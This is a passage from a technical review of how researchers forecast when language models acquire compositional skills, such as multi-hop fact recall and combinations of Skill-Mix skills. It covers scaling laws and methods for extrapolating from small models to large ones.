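The number of possible questions in the larger dataset also grows, from 40,000 with two hops to 800,000 with three and 16 million with four. The successful training sets contained 50%, 25% and 12.5% of these, so the model needed more examples for longer chains but a smaller share of the possible questions.

To find out what determines how much data is needed, Yao and colleagues kept the chains at four hops but allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions. The original 20,000 questions were then enough. As they allowed more relations, the number of questions needed rose rapidly. The main difficulty was therefore the number of possible sequences of relations rather than the number of facts in a chain, so a forecaster needs to know more than the number of hops.

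The number of relations can also affect how large a model has to be. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives two theoretical ways to answer questions with k hops and R relations immediately. The first represents each token by a list of numbers whose length is proportional to R^k. With 20 relations, that is 400 times a base length for two hops and 160,000 times for four. The second uses a very wide layer whose size depends on the number of facts but not on k, so the required model size need not grow exponentially with the number of hops.

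The number of layers also matters. Yao and colleagues found that their model looked up the people in a chain one after another, using deeper layers for later people. They then trained models with fewer layers on the smaller dataset, using amounts of data that had been enough for the standard 12-layer model.

| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
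| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

These were preliminary runs, but they suggest that a forecast based on data alone can fail if the model is too shallow. Yao and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of layers L must satisfy

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where k is the number of hops, p the precision in bits, d the width of the model and H its number of attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens). The proof explains why depth should eventually matter, but it is no use for setting a threshold. For the standard model in these experiments at 16-bit precision, the formula would not require a second layer until a question had more than a million hops.

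Making the model larger in every respect did not reduce the data requirement. On the smaller dataset, models with up to about 770 million parameters, six times as many as the original, crossed the 80% mark at the same amounts of data. A pretrained GPT-2 model needed the same multiples as before on the larger dataset and higher multiples on the smaller one. The researchers ran each check only once.

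The order of training made a much bigger difference. When the model practised two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop questions, it learned four hops from 5 times the two-hop data instead of 100 times. Including the 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions used in the earlier stages, it needed 232,000 questions instead of 2 million. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped only a little. Datasets with the same number of each type of question can therefore have very different thresholds, depending on the order in which the model sees the questions.

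### Whether a model learns each fact twice

One possible reason a transformer needs examples of combinations is that it processes text through its layers in a fixed order. To answer "Who is the boss of Bob's mother?", it has to identify the mother in its earlier layers and then look up her boss in later ones. If it has stored the boss only in the earlier layers, it can't go back to retrieve that fact, so it may need a second copy in the later layers.

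In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) measured how much information models had to store. They trained small transformers on facts about invented people, each with 17 relations to other people and 4 other properties, such as an employer. This allows 17 × 21 two-hop questions about each person.

| How the model answers two-hop questions | Facts stored per person |
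|---|---|
| One copy of each fact serves both steps | 21 |
| Separate copies for the first and second step | 42 |
| A separate memory of every two-hop answer | 357 |

Earlier research found that transformers can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. For each of the three methods, the researchers calculated how much information a model must hold to achieve its measured performance. The estimate for separate copies came closest to the 2-bit limit. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, one copy appeared to be enough.

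This evidence is indirect, and the limit is uncertain, since Johnston and colleagues measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts. They also looked for the intermediate person in the models' internal states and found no clear sign. Their tests on new questions are more convincing. The models could answer a new two-hop question if the training questions had used its first fact as a first step and its second fact as a second step. The models failed if either fact had never appeared in the required position, even though they had learned that fact from single-fact questions.

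In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that their model failed whenever the second fact had never appeared as a second step in training. But after long training, their model improved on questions where only the first fact was new to two-hop questions, which Johnston's models never did. The reason for this difference is unclear because the two studies used different data and models. Both found that the second fact must have appeared as a second step, so that requirement is safer to build into a forecast than one about the first fact.

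Zhang and colleagues then changed the model to pass its results through the same layers a second time. One copy of a fact could now serve both steps, and the model answered all four types of new question, including those with a new second fact. This supports the two-copy explanation. A threshold measured on ordinary transformers may therefore be much too high for models that reuse their layers.

The wording of the examples matters too. Karmim and colleagues compared training text that named the person in the middle with text that did not, such as a sentence giving the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend. Accuracy on new two-hop questions about the same people rose to 54% with text that left out the name, but stayed at 2% with text that included it. A forecaster who counted both kinds of sentence would greatly overestimate the amount of useful data. Training on two-hop examples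 also did not help with three-hop questions, where accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% in every version of the experiment.

A small model may fail to combine facts even when it has enough capacity to do so. In another experiment, Johnston and colleagues used 4 relations instead of 17, with ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. Some small models filled their capacity by memorizing two-hop answers separately. They never learned the single facts they needed for combining, because they would first have had to get worse at the answers they had memorized.

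### Which thresholds could be calculated for real text

Ordinary text seems to be an inefficient source of two-hop practice. After a trillion tokens of filtered web text, the best 8-billion-parameter models in *Physics of Language Models* solved only about half of the birth-year puzzles, even though they did not have to recall any facts. Changing the wording or the kind of fact made little difference.

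Yao's model was about 65 times smaller and learned to answer two-hop questions from 20,000 examples. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model's training questions had exactly the same form as the test questions. Still, it suggests that total token count is a poor measure of how much relevant practice a model has had. *Physics of Language Models* advises developers to add simple two-hop examples to pretraining well before the first trillion tokens. This seems sensible, but the paper's large runs did not test it, because they all used the same web data.

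To apply the artificial thresholds to a real corpus, a forecaster would need to find equivalents for the quantities they depend on.

| Threshold | What a forecaster can count | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings of a skill (Michaud, Nam) | Passages that state a particular fact | A full list of skills, and the number of sightings each needs |
| Connected pairs (Lubana) | Nouns and the properties that occur with them | Clearly separate classes, and the number of training steps |
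| Questions per chain length (Yao) | Facts and relations in a public database | How often the text combines them without naming the middle |
| Facts seen in each position (Johnston, Zhang) | Some sentences that use a fact as a second step | A reliable way to find the rest |

The number of times a model must see something to learn it is easiest to estimate for single facts, because researchers can compare how often a fact appears in a public corpus with whether a model has learned it. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting future abilities from how often a skill would help to predict the training text. But nobody knows how to count those occasions for a skill such as noticing that a question needs two lookups.

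The percolation threshold would probably be too low to be useful. With a million entities and 10,000 properties, reaching it would take only about 100,000 different pairs, and a trillion tokens would contain many times that number. Real properties also apply to more than one class, as "old" does to lawyers and telephones, so paths would soon connect almost everything, including things that do not belong together.

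Yao's results suggest that a forecaster could at least try to measure the ratio of combined statements to the facts they use. In the larger dataset, the successful training sets had 5 questions per fact for two hops, about 33 for three and 250 for four. Applying these figures directly to real text would be unwise because they depend on the number of relations and the order of training, and because real text states many facts indirectly.

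Researchers can already calculate from real text how fast a model's overall loss will fall with more data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does this using only two measurements of the text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. The other is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text. The predictions closely matched results from models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The method predicts the slope of the loss curve but does not identify which skills a model learns along the way.

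Currently, the most practical way to find the threshold for a particular combination is to train models on ordinary text with different numbers of examples added, as Chan and colleagues did. They found that their small models' threshold for comparing areas was between about 110,000 and 1.1 million tokens of comparisons. Testing a few amounts in between would narrow that range and take little compute. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether the threshold changes with model size, which a forecaster has to know before applying it to a model too expensive to train twice.

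## Forecasting larger combinations from falling loss

Measuring a threshold for one combination at a time is impractical when there are thousands of skills and millions of pairs. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) instead tried to forecast many combinations at once from a model's overall loss alone. Their main result is that halving a model's excess loss should make it about as good at pairs of skills as it was at single skills. Unlike the quantization model, the theory does not predict when a model will learn any particular skill.

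### From loss to mistakes

The theory starts from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the loss is

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and the other two terms make up the excess loss. Using ten times as many parameters divides the first of these two terms by 2.2, and using ten times as much data divides the second by 1.9, so doing both roughly halves the excess loss. For example, going from 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens to 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens lowers the excess loss from 0.84 to 0.41, but lowers the total loss by only 17%, from 2.53 to 2.11.

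Arora and Goyal connect excess loss with mistakes by imagining that multiple-choice questions are added to ordinary text. Their example uses a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." When asked who feared violence, people are certain it was the councilmen, so a perfect model would have a loss of zero. A model that gives each answer a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, all of it excess. Arora and Goyal assume that the average loss on such questions stays close to the excess loss on ordinary text, within a factor of perhaps 1.1.

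In the theory, a text counts as failed if the loss on its questions adds up to at least 0.5. If this total averages δ per text, at most a share 2δ of the texts can fail, because more failures would push the average above δ. Halving the excess loss therefore halves the largest possible share of failed texts, θ.

### Why the mistakes cannot all fall on a few skills

Understanding Winograd's sentence takes several skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, interpreting "because" and knowing that demonstrations can turn violent. Arora and Goyal assume that every text requires k skills drawn at random from a long list. They represent this as a graph that links each text to the skills it needs. A model's error rate on a skill is its failure rate on the texts that need that skill. A failed text counts against all its skills, even if only one of them caused the failure.

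Suppose each text needs eight skills and a model fails 10% of the texts. If the model always failed at a fifth of all skills, it would fail about 83% of texts, because only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of texts would need none of those skills. The 10% failure rate rules this out, but the model could still always fail at about 1.3% of the skills.

A model might also fail only those texts that happen to need several weak skills, which would concentrate its mistakes as much as possible. The proof covers this case by counting. Among T texts, there are about 2^(H·T) ways to choose a share θ as the failures, where

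H = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ)

For any one choice, consider the chance that a share q of the failed texts' lines leads to a given fraction α of the skills, when q is larger than α. This chance is about 2^(−kθR·T), where

R = q log₂(q/α) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − α))

If kθR is greater than H, the chance that a given choice of failed texts is that lopsided shrinks faster than the number of choices grows, so almost certainly none of them is.

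With eight skills per text, 10% of texts failed and α = 20%, this happens once q passes 61%. At most 61% of the failed texts' lines can therefore lead to any one fifth of the skills, and the rest must be spread over the others. It follows that at least 80% of skills have an error rate no higher than

qθ/α = 0.61 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 31%

The limit is 40% if texts need four skills each and 24% if they need 16. Texts that need more skills give a better guarantee because each failure is spread over more skills.

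### The predicted doubling

The same argument works for pairs of skills. Arora and Goyal randomly group the texts into bundles of two. If each text needs eight skills, a bundle needs 16, which they treat as eight random pairs. A bundle fails if either of its texts fails, so a 5% failure rate for texts means at most 10% for bundles. These are the numbers from the example above, with pairs in place of single skills, so at least 80% of pairs have an error rate of 31% or less.

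If a loss of δ guarantees some level of competence on single skills, a loss of δ/k′ guarantees the same level on sets of k′ skills, as long as k′ is no larger than k. This resembles the product rule, under which a model that is 90% accurate on single skills would get 0.95² ≈ 90% on pairs after halving its error rate. Halving it again would give 0.975⁴ ≈ 90% on sets of four.

The table applies the rule to a model that is assumed to be good at single skills with 1 billion parameters.

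| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Excess loss | Skills combined as well as one was at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.84 | 1 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.41 | 2 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.20 | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.10 | 8 |

Compute grows with parameters times tokens, so each step takes 100 times as much compute as the one before. Ten times the compute raises the number of skills a model can combine by about 41%.

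Arora and Goyal give a similar example with 10,000 skills. If a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills, one trained on 10 trillion should be good at most sets of eight. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such sets, so the training text can include only a tiny fraction of them. But the theory assumes the model can generalize to new sets rather than explaining how it does. The scaling law describes the loss on text the model has not seen, and under the theory's assumptions most of the larger combinations in that text are new.

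### How well the premises hold

The numbers in the scaling law are less certain than they appear in the table. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit has exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. With those exponents, three steps of the table would divide the excess loss by almost 12 instead of 8, and a developer could reach sets of eight skills with about 110,000 times the starting compute instead of a million times.

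Besiroglu and colleagues also estimate the unavoidable loss at 1.82 instead of 1.69. A model with a measured loss of 1.95 has an excess loss of 0.26 by the old figure and 0.13 by the new one, so the forecast differs by a factor of two. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that the text alone cannot show how much of a model's loss is unavoidable. This uncertainty matters more as models improve, because the excess loss becomes small compared with it. The formula is also less accurate far outside the range of data it was fitted to. On one collection of training runs, *Skaling* (2026) reports an error about three times as large there as within the range.

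Loss may also stop falling if the training text comes from other models, which tend to leave out rare material. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) showed this in theory and in experiments in *A Tale of Tails*. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When it learned from another model's answers, its improvement levelled off and it failed to learn some divisors that it learned from correct data. In their theory, mixing in even a little original data eventually restores progress, but after a delay inversely proportional to the share of original data, so the delay would be ten times as long with 1% as with 10%.

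The link between excess loss and mistakes has only partial support. Arora and Goyal prove that if the excess loss at some point in a text is ε, there is a two-choice question about the next word that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). But the question is artificial, since it asks which of two long lists contains the next word. Also, halving ε lowers this limit by only 29%, but the theory requires mistakes to fall in proportion to excess loss.

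Random mixing of skills is probably the least realistic assumption. Legal arguments and metaphors occur together far less often than two steps of algebra do. Arora and Goyal allow for separate subject areas, such as news, science and code, but say they cannot predict how fast the loss falls within each. If code makes up 5% of the excess loss and stays the same while the rest halves, the total still falls by 47.5%, which a forecaster could easily mistake for progress in every area.

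The guarantee covers most combinations, weighted by how often their skills occur, but not any particular one, so a rare pair that worries a developer could easily be an exception. It also covers only text like the training data. Karmim's models could recall single facts but not combine them. This does not contradict the theory, because their training text contained no two-hop statements about the people in question.

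The result is also a lower bound, so models may acquire combinations much earlier than it predicts, and a developer could not use it to show that an ability is still far away. A forecaster also has to test single skills to find where the doubling starts, because the result does not give that point. If the loss on questions equals the excess loss per token, the smallest model in the table has no guarantee even for single skills, because 2δ is 1.68 and the argument holds only when 2δ is below 1.

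A related theory predicts much more sudden progress. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) connects two skills if some text uses both, and assumes that a model can combine skills joined by a path of connections. If a share γ of skills belongs to the largest connected group, the model can combine m skills with probability at least γ^m. γ is close to zero when skills average one connection each, but rises to about 94% when they average three, which makes the lower bound 88% for pairs and 61% for sets of eight. The two theories use similar graphs but differ on how gradually combinations appear, so this has to be measured in experiments.

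### Testing combinations of language skills

Arora and Goyal's paper inspired *Skill-Mix*, a test that Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) designed with both of them. It uses 101 language skills that each have a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as beekeeping. The tester picks k skills and one topic at random and asks the model for a text of at most k − 1 sentences that shows all the skills. The prompt includes definitions and examples of the skills, and the model may revise its first answer. In one example, GPT-4 had to combine self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical argument and everyday physics in a text about duelling. Its duellist called victory "in this dance with steel" as certain as an object falling to the ground.

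GPT-4 also graded the answers, giving one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The researchers tested 100 combinations for each value of k. They gave each model three attempts, graded every attempt three times and used the majority grade on each point. The table shows how often at least one attempt got full marks. The second figure in each cell is from a stricter version, which left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned it by name.

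| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 5%, 3% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | – | – |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 22%, 6% | 5%, 0% | 2%, 0% | – | – |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 28%, 22% | 2%, 0% | 0%, 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53%, 40% | 20%, 4% | 8%, 0% | 4%, 0% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94%, 95% | 68%, 66% | 52%, 48% | 36%, 12% | 29%, 8% |

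These scores are higher than a user would see from one attempt. GPT-4's 36% on five skills means a single attempt succeeded between 12% and 36% of the time, depending on how concentrated the successes were on easy combinations.

Scores also depend on the grader. Llama 2 70B scored 90% on pairs when it graded itself, instead of 28%. Yu, Kaur and colleagues checked samples by hand and found GPT-4 to be the more reliable grader. In a small test with five human graders, GPT-4 differed from their average about as much as they differed from one another.

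The three Llama 2 models come closest to testing the predicted doubling, because they share the same training data and method. Yu, Kaur and colleagues report that performance dropped off at two skills for the smallest model and at three for the other two, which is the direction the theory predicts. But the models are a weak test of how fast the number of skills should rise. The largest has ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but both were trained on about 2 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, the largest model's excess loss would be only about 1.5 to 1.7 times lower, so the theory would predict a rise from two skills to about three. The result matches, but the scores involved are 5% and 2%, and the middle model did slightly better than the largest on three skills.

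Model size predicted performance poorly across families. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, generally did worse than Llama 2 70B. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so the model's much higher scores can't be placed on the theory's scale.

### Whether the combinations were new

Yu, Kaur and colleagues also estimated how often GPT-4 could have seen the same combination in training. If an average skill appears in a share p of short texts, an average topic in a share t, and the corpus has S sentences, the expected number of examples of one particular combination is at most about

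p^k · t · S

They had GPT-4 label random samples from RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. After leaving out the common skills, they estimated that p was at most 1.44%, t at most 0.22% and S at most 50 billion.

| Skills combined | Expected examples of each combination |
|---|---|
| 3 | 328 |
| 4 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.001 |

A model could have seen most combinations of three or four skills. At most 7% of five-skill combinations would appear in the corpus, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so over a third of its successes must have been on new combinations, as were nearly all of its successes with six skills.

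The argument for five skills is fragile because it depends on the size of GPT-4's training data, which is secret. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* that with 2 trillion tokens, the share of combinations that would appear in the data rises from 7% to 11%, which almost eliminates the evidence. The argument for six skills has more room for error. Even with 10 trillion tokens, less than 1% of combinations would appear, compared with GPT-4's 8% success rate.

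That 8% probably represents only two or three successful answers, because only about 32 of the 100 sets of six skills would contain none of the 17 common ones. The calculation also assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. The evidence that GPT-4 produced some new combinations is reasonable, but it gives only a rough idea of how many.

### Training on small combinations and testing on larger ones

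Zhao and colleagues tested whether models can learn to combine more skills without becoming larger. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on 13,957 short texts that GPT-4 had written and given full marks. Each text showed one, two or three skills, and those with two or three used only literary and rhetorical skills. The main test used skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense, which appeared in the fine-tuning texts only one at a time.

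| Model and fine-tuning texts | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, none | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B, single skills only | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B, up to two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B, up to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 85% | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B, single skills only | 97% | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
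| Mistral 7B, up to two skills | 97% | 85% | 37% | 17% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B, up to three skills | 97% | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Fine-tuning on single skills nearly doubled Llama's score on one skill but barely changed its score on combinations of three. Fine-tuning on combinations of other skills raised its score on three from 4% to 37%, so most of the improvement came from learning to combine skills rather than from learning the skills themselves. Both models also improved on combinations of four, which were larger than any in the fine-tuning texts, but Llama improved very little on combinations of five.

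Zhao and colleagues consider this result beyond the scope of Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only combinations no larger than those in the training text. The models had probably seen richer texts in pretraining, so the result does not contradict the theory. However, fewer than 14,000 suitable texts changed the scores more than the difference in size between the Llama 2 models did, so a forecast based on parameter and token counts can quickly become outdated.

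Another experiment supports the theory's prediction that models learn more from texts that combine more skills. Llama learned more from 8,000 texts, some of which combined three skills, than from about 10,000 texts that combined at most two. On tests that drew on all the skills, it scored 30% instead of 17% on sets of three skills, and 11% instead of 1% on sets of four. The number of skills per text may therefore matter more than the number of texts.

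GPT-4 wrote the fine-tuning texts and graded the answers, so it might have favoured models that imitated its style. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus graded the answers instead, the scores were generally higher, but the fine-tuned model's advantage remained. The researchers did not repeat the training with different random seeds because of the cost.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published Skill-Mix results across different numbers of skills for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) used Skill-Mix with only single skills and pairs, and *Skill Neologisms* (2026) used it to teach two skills to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

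The closest recent measurement is in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), by He, Yang and colleagues, including Arora. Their test, Skill²-Bench, has 300 tasks of two to ten steps. Neighbouring steps come from different fields, and each step depends on earlier answers. For example, a model might have to solve a geometry problem and then use the result to plan a schedule. The table compares average accuracy per step on tasks that use one skill throughout with that on tasks that mix several, in five fields including mathematics and coding.

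| Model | One skill throughout | Mixed skills | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 28.4% | 15.8% | 56% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 31.4% | 22.1% | 70% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 33.7% | 26.0% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% | 93% |

The larger Qwen3 models lost a smaller share of their accuracy when skills were mixed, and the leading models lost only about 6%. The most common failure was to keep using the skill from the previous step, for example by giving a short number when the next step asked for creative writing. Models failed in a similar way on Xu's invented-symbol tasks, where they often applied only one of two operations.

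These results can't confirm the doubling either. They are averages per step, so they do not show how many skills a model can combine without a mistake. He et al. also do not relate them to loss. Nobody appears to have compared the predicted doubling directly with data.

A researcher could run a small version of that comparison by training models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 million, 2 billion and 20 billion tokens, respectively. They could then check whether the second model handles pairs of skills, and the third handles sets of four, as well as the first handles single skills. The largest run would need about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which would cost a few hundred dollars at the rate reported in *Physics of Language Models*. Models this small would fail Skill-Mix itself, so the test would have to use simple texts and multiple-choice questions like those in the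 theory.

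## Extrapolating from smaller models to larger ones

Training a series of small models is also the most common way to forecast a large one's performance, and requires no theory of skills. A forecaster tests the small models on a task, fits a curve to their scores and extends it to the size of the planned model.

The small models can be the developer's own or ones that others have released. The forecaster picks a predictor, usually compute, loss or the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. To check the curve relating this predictor to scores, the forecaster fits it only to the models trained with less compute, then predicts the scores of those trained with the most, called held-out models. The error is the average gap between predicted and actual scores, in percentage points.

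A small error on held-out models does not guarantee a good forecast for much larger models. In an invented example, two logistic curves fit the same small models, but curve A has a ceiling of 100% and curve B has a ceiling of 30%.

| Compute (operations) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁰ | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 × 10²¹ | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 3.2 × 10²¹ | 11.9% | 11.6% |
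| 3.2 × 10²² | 50% | 26% |

On the four small models, the two curves differ by at most about 0.3 points. A score of 12% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1 point, so the forecaster can't tell which curve is right. Reducing that error to 0.1 points would take about 100,000 questions. Holding out the fourth model doesn't help, because both curves predict its score about equally well. At ten times the fourth model's compute, one curve gives almost twice the accuracy of the other. A forecaster who wants to predict performance at ten times the compute should therefore hold out models with at least ten times the compute of those used in the fit.

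### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

The simplest method uses compute alone. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each test. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves the left side, which is the same as taking the square root of the accuracy. A model at 10% would rise to 32%, then 56%, then 75%. The curve is S-shaped, like a logistic curve, but has only two constants to fit.

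The Apple researchers carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 tests, the average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. A formula that allows the trend to bend had an average error of 2.5 points, though each formula was more accurate on six of the tests.

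These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. The models in this comparison shared a training method and were all trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The basic formula also assumes that accuracy approaches 100% with enough compute, so it would favour curve A in the example above even if A were wrong. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling to allow for faulty test questions, but a forecaster would still have to estimate that ceiling.

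A direct fit also applies to only one kind of training data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that models trained with the same compute but on different data differed in accuracy on tests including HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

OpenAI demonstrated a direct fit early on, with GPT-4 in 2023. As Krajewski and colleagues recount, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and predicted GPT-4's result from models with about a thousandth of the compute. Most later studies have extrapolated over a much smaller range of compute. But the smaller models could already solve some of the problems, and performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

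### Going through the loss

A two-stage fit first predicts the loss from compute and then predicts accuracy from the loss. Some versions replace the overall loss with the loss on the correct answer. Meta used this approach for Llama 3, fitting a logistic curve in the second stage.

Loss puts models of different sizes, trained for different lengths of time, on one scale. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve of accuracy against loss for each task, whether they had trained on repeated text or on paraphrases of it. A developer can therefore include checkpoints from unfinished runs in the second stage, which gives many more points to fit.

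The disadvantage of a two-stage fit is that errors from the two curves can add up. Suppose accuracy rises by 5 points whenever the loss falls by 0.02. If the first curve predicts a loss 0.02 too low, the accuracy forecast will be 5 points too high before the second curve adds its own error. Krajewski and colleagues compared both approaches and found that the direct fit extrapolated better. They tested only their own laboratory's models, so a two-stage fit may still be better for developers whose runs vary more in size and length.

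### Using many released models

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 existing models from 21 families, such as Llama 2 and Falcon. Compute doesn't predict ability well across families because some developers get much more ability from the same amount. The paper therefore uses the models' scores on eight standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

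These scores tend to rise together. Principal component analysis reduced the eight scores to three numbers that preserved about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and rose linearly with the logarithm of compute within each model family. The researchers then used the weaker models to fit a logistic curve that predicts accuracy on a new task from the three numbers, and tested it on the stronger models. The table compares the typical error (root mean square) on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent.

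| Task | Error when predicting from compute | Error when predicting from other test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 25 points | 11 points |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 35 points | 10 points |

Four months after publishing their fitted curves in May 2024, Ruan and colleagues also checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the predictions held up. Few other studies of extrapolation across models have fixed their predictions in advance.

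The method also worked for agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal. The researchers held out GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on one collection of tasks and predicted their scores with a typical error of about 1.5 points. On another collection, the error for GPT-4 was 6 points. Programming scores had the largest weight in both forecasts. This may mean that programming is an important component of agent tasks, but a statistical weight alone does not establish that.

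The method requires the new model's scores on the standard tests, which do not exist until someone has trained it. For a planned model, a forecaster would first have to predict those scores from compute, which makes the method another two-stage fit. It is more useful for predicting scores on a test that takes many resources to run from scores on tests that take few. This doesn't require all 47 models in the original fit, since a well-chosen set of 12 gave nearly the same curves.

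### Predicting written answers over many attempts

Much of this work uses multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to rank the options. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) had models write out solutions to 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They measured pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

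One study used checkpoints of eight Pythia models to predict the score of the largest, which has 12 billion parameters, from checkpoints trained with less compute. It tried three predictors: compute; parameters and tokens as separate variables; and the probability that a model assigns to a correct reference solution. All three predicted about equally well. With compute as the predictor and up to 100 attempts per problem on GSM8K, the forecasts became reliable when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models trained with at least about a thirtieth.

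The errors at that point were around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate is 2%, an error of that size puts the forecast as low as 1.4% or as high as 3.0%. A developer could tell from such a forecast that the model will still fail most problems, but not when it will stop failing them.

The fitted ceilings were much less trustworthy. For a single attempt on GSM8K, the compute formula put the maximum pass rate at about 14%, and the formula with separate parameters and tokens put it at about 2%. Some of Krajewski's larger models, which had trained partly on mathematical text, scored above 50%. At best, such ceilings apply to one kind of training data, and the two formulas' disagreement suggests that the results used to fit them barely constrained the ceilings.

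The formula based on reference solutions had the most stable constants. On GSM8K, they hardly changed even when the researchers fitted them to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. On MATH, the formula's main constant was stable only over a hundredfold range of compute. The greater stability did not make the formula's predictions more accurate overall.

### When every small model scores at chance

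All of these methods need some models that have begun to learn the task. If four small models score 24%, 26%, 25% and 25% on questions with four options, accuracy could start to rise at ten times the compute, at a thousand times, or never. A forecaster who had only the smaller models' scores on the birth-year puzzle would face the same problem. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing because the noise disturbed the fit. If all of a forecaster's models scored in that range, leaving them out would leave no data to fit.

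More attempts can help if a model has a tiny chance of success. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. But more attempts also produce more lucky guesses, especially when the answer is a short number.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on the task itself. This made accuracy start to rise in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved the start further. The researchers described accuracy with the formula

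accuracy = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

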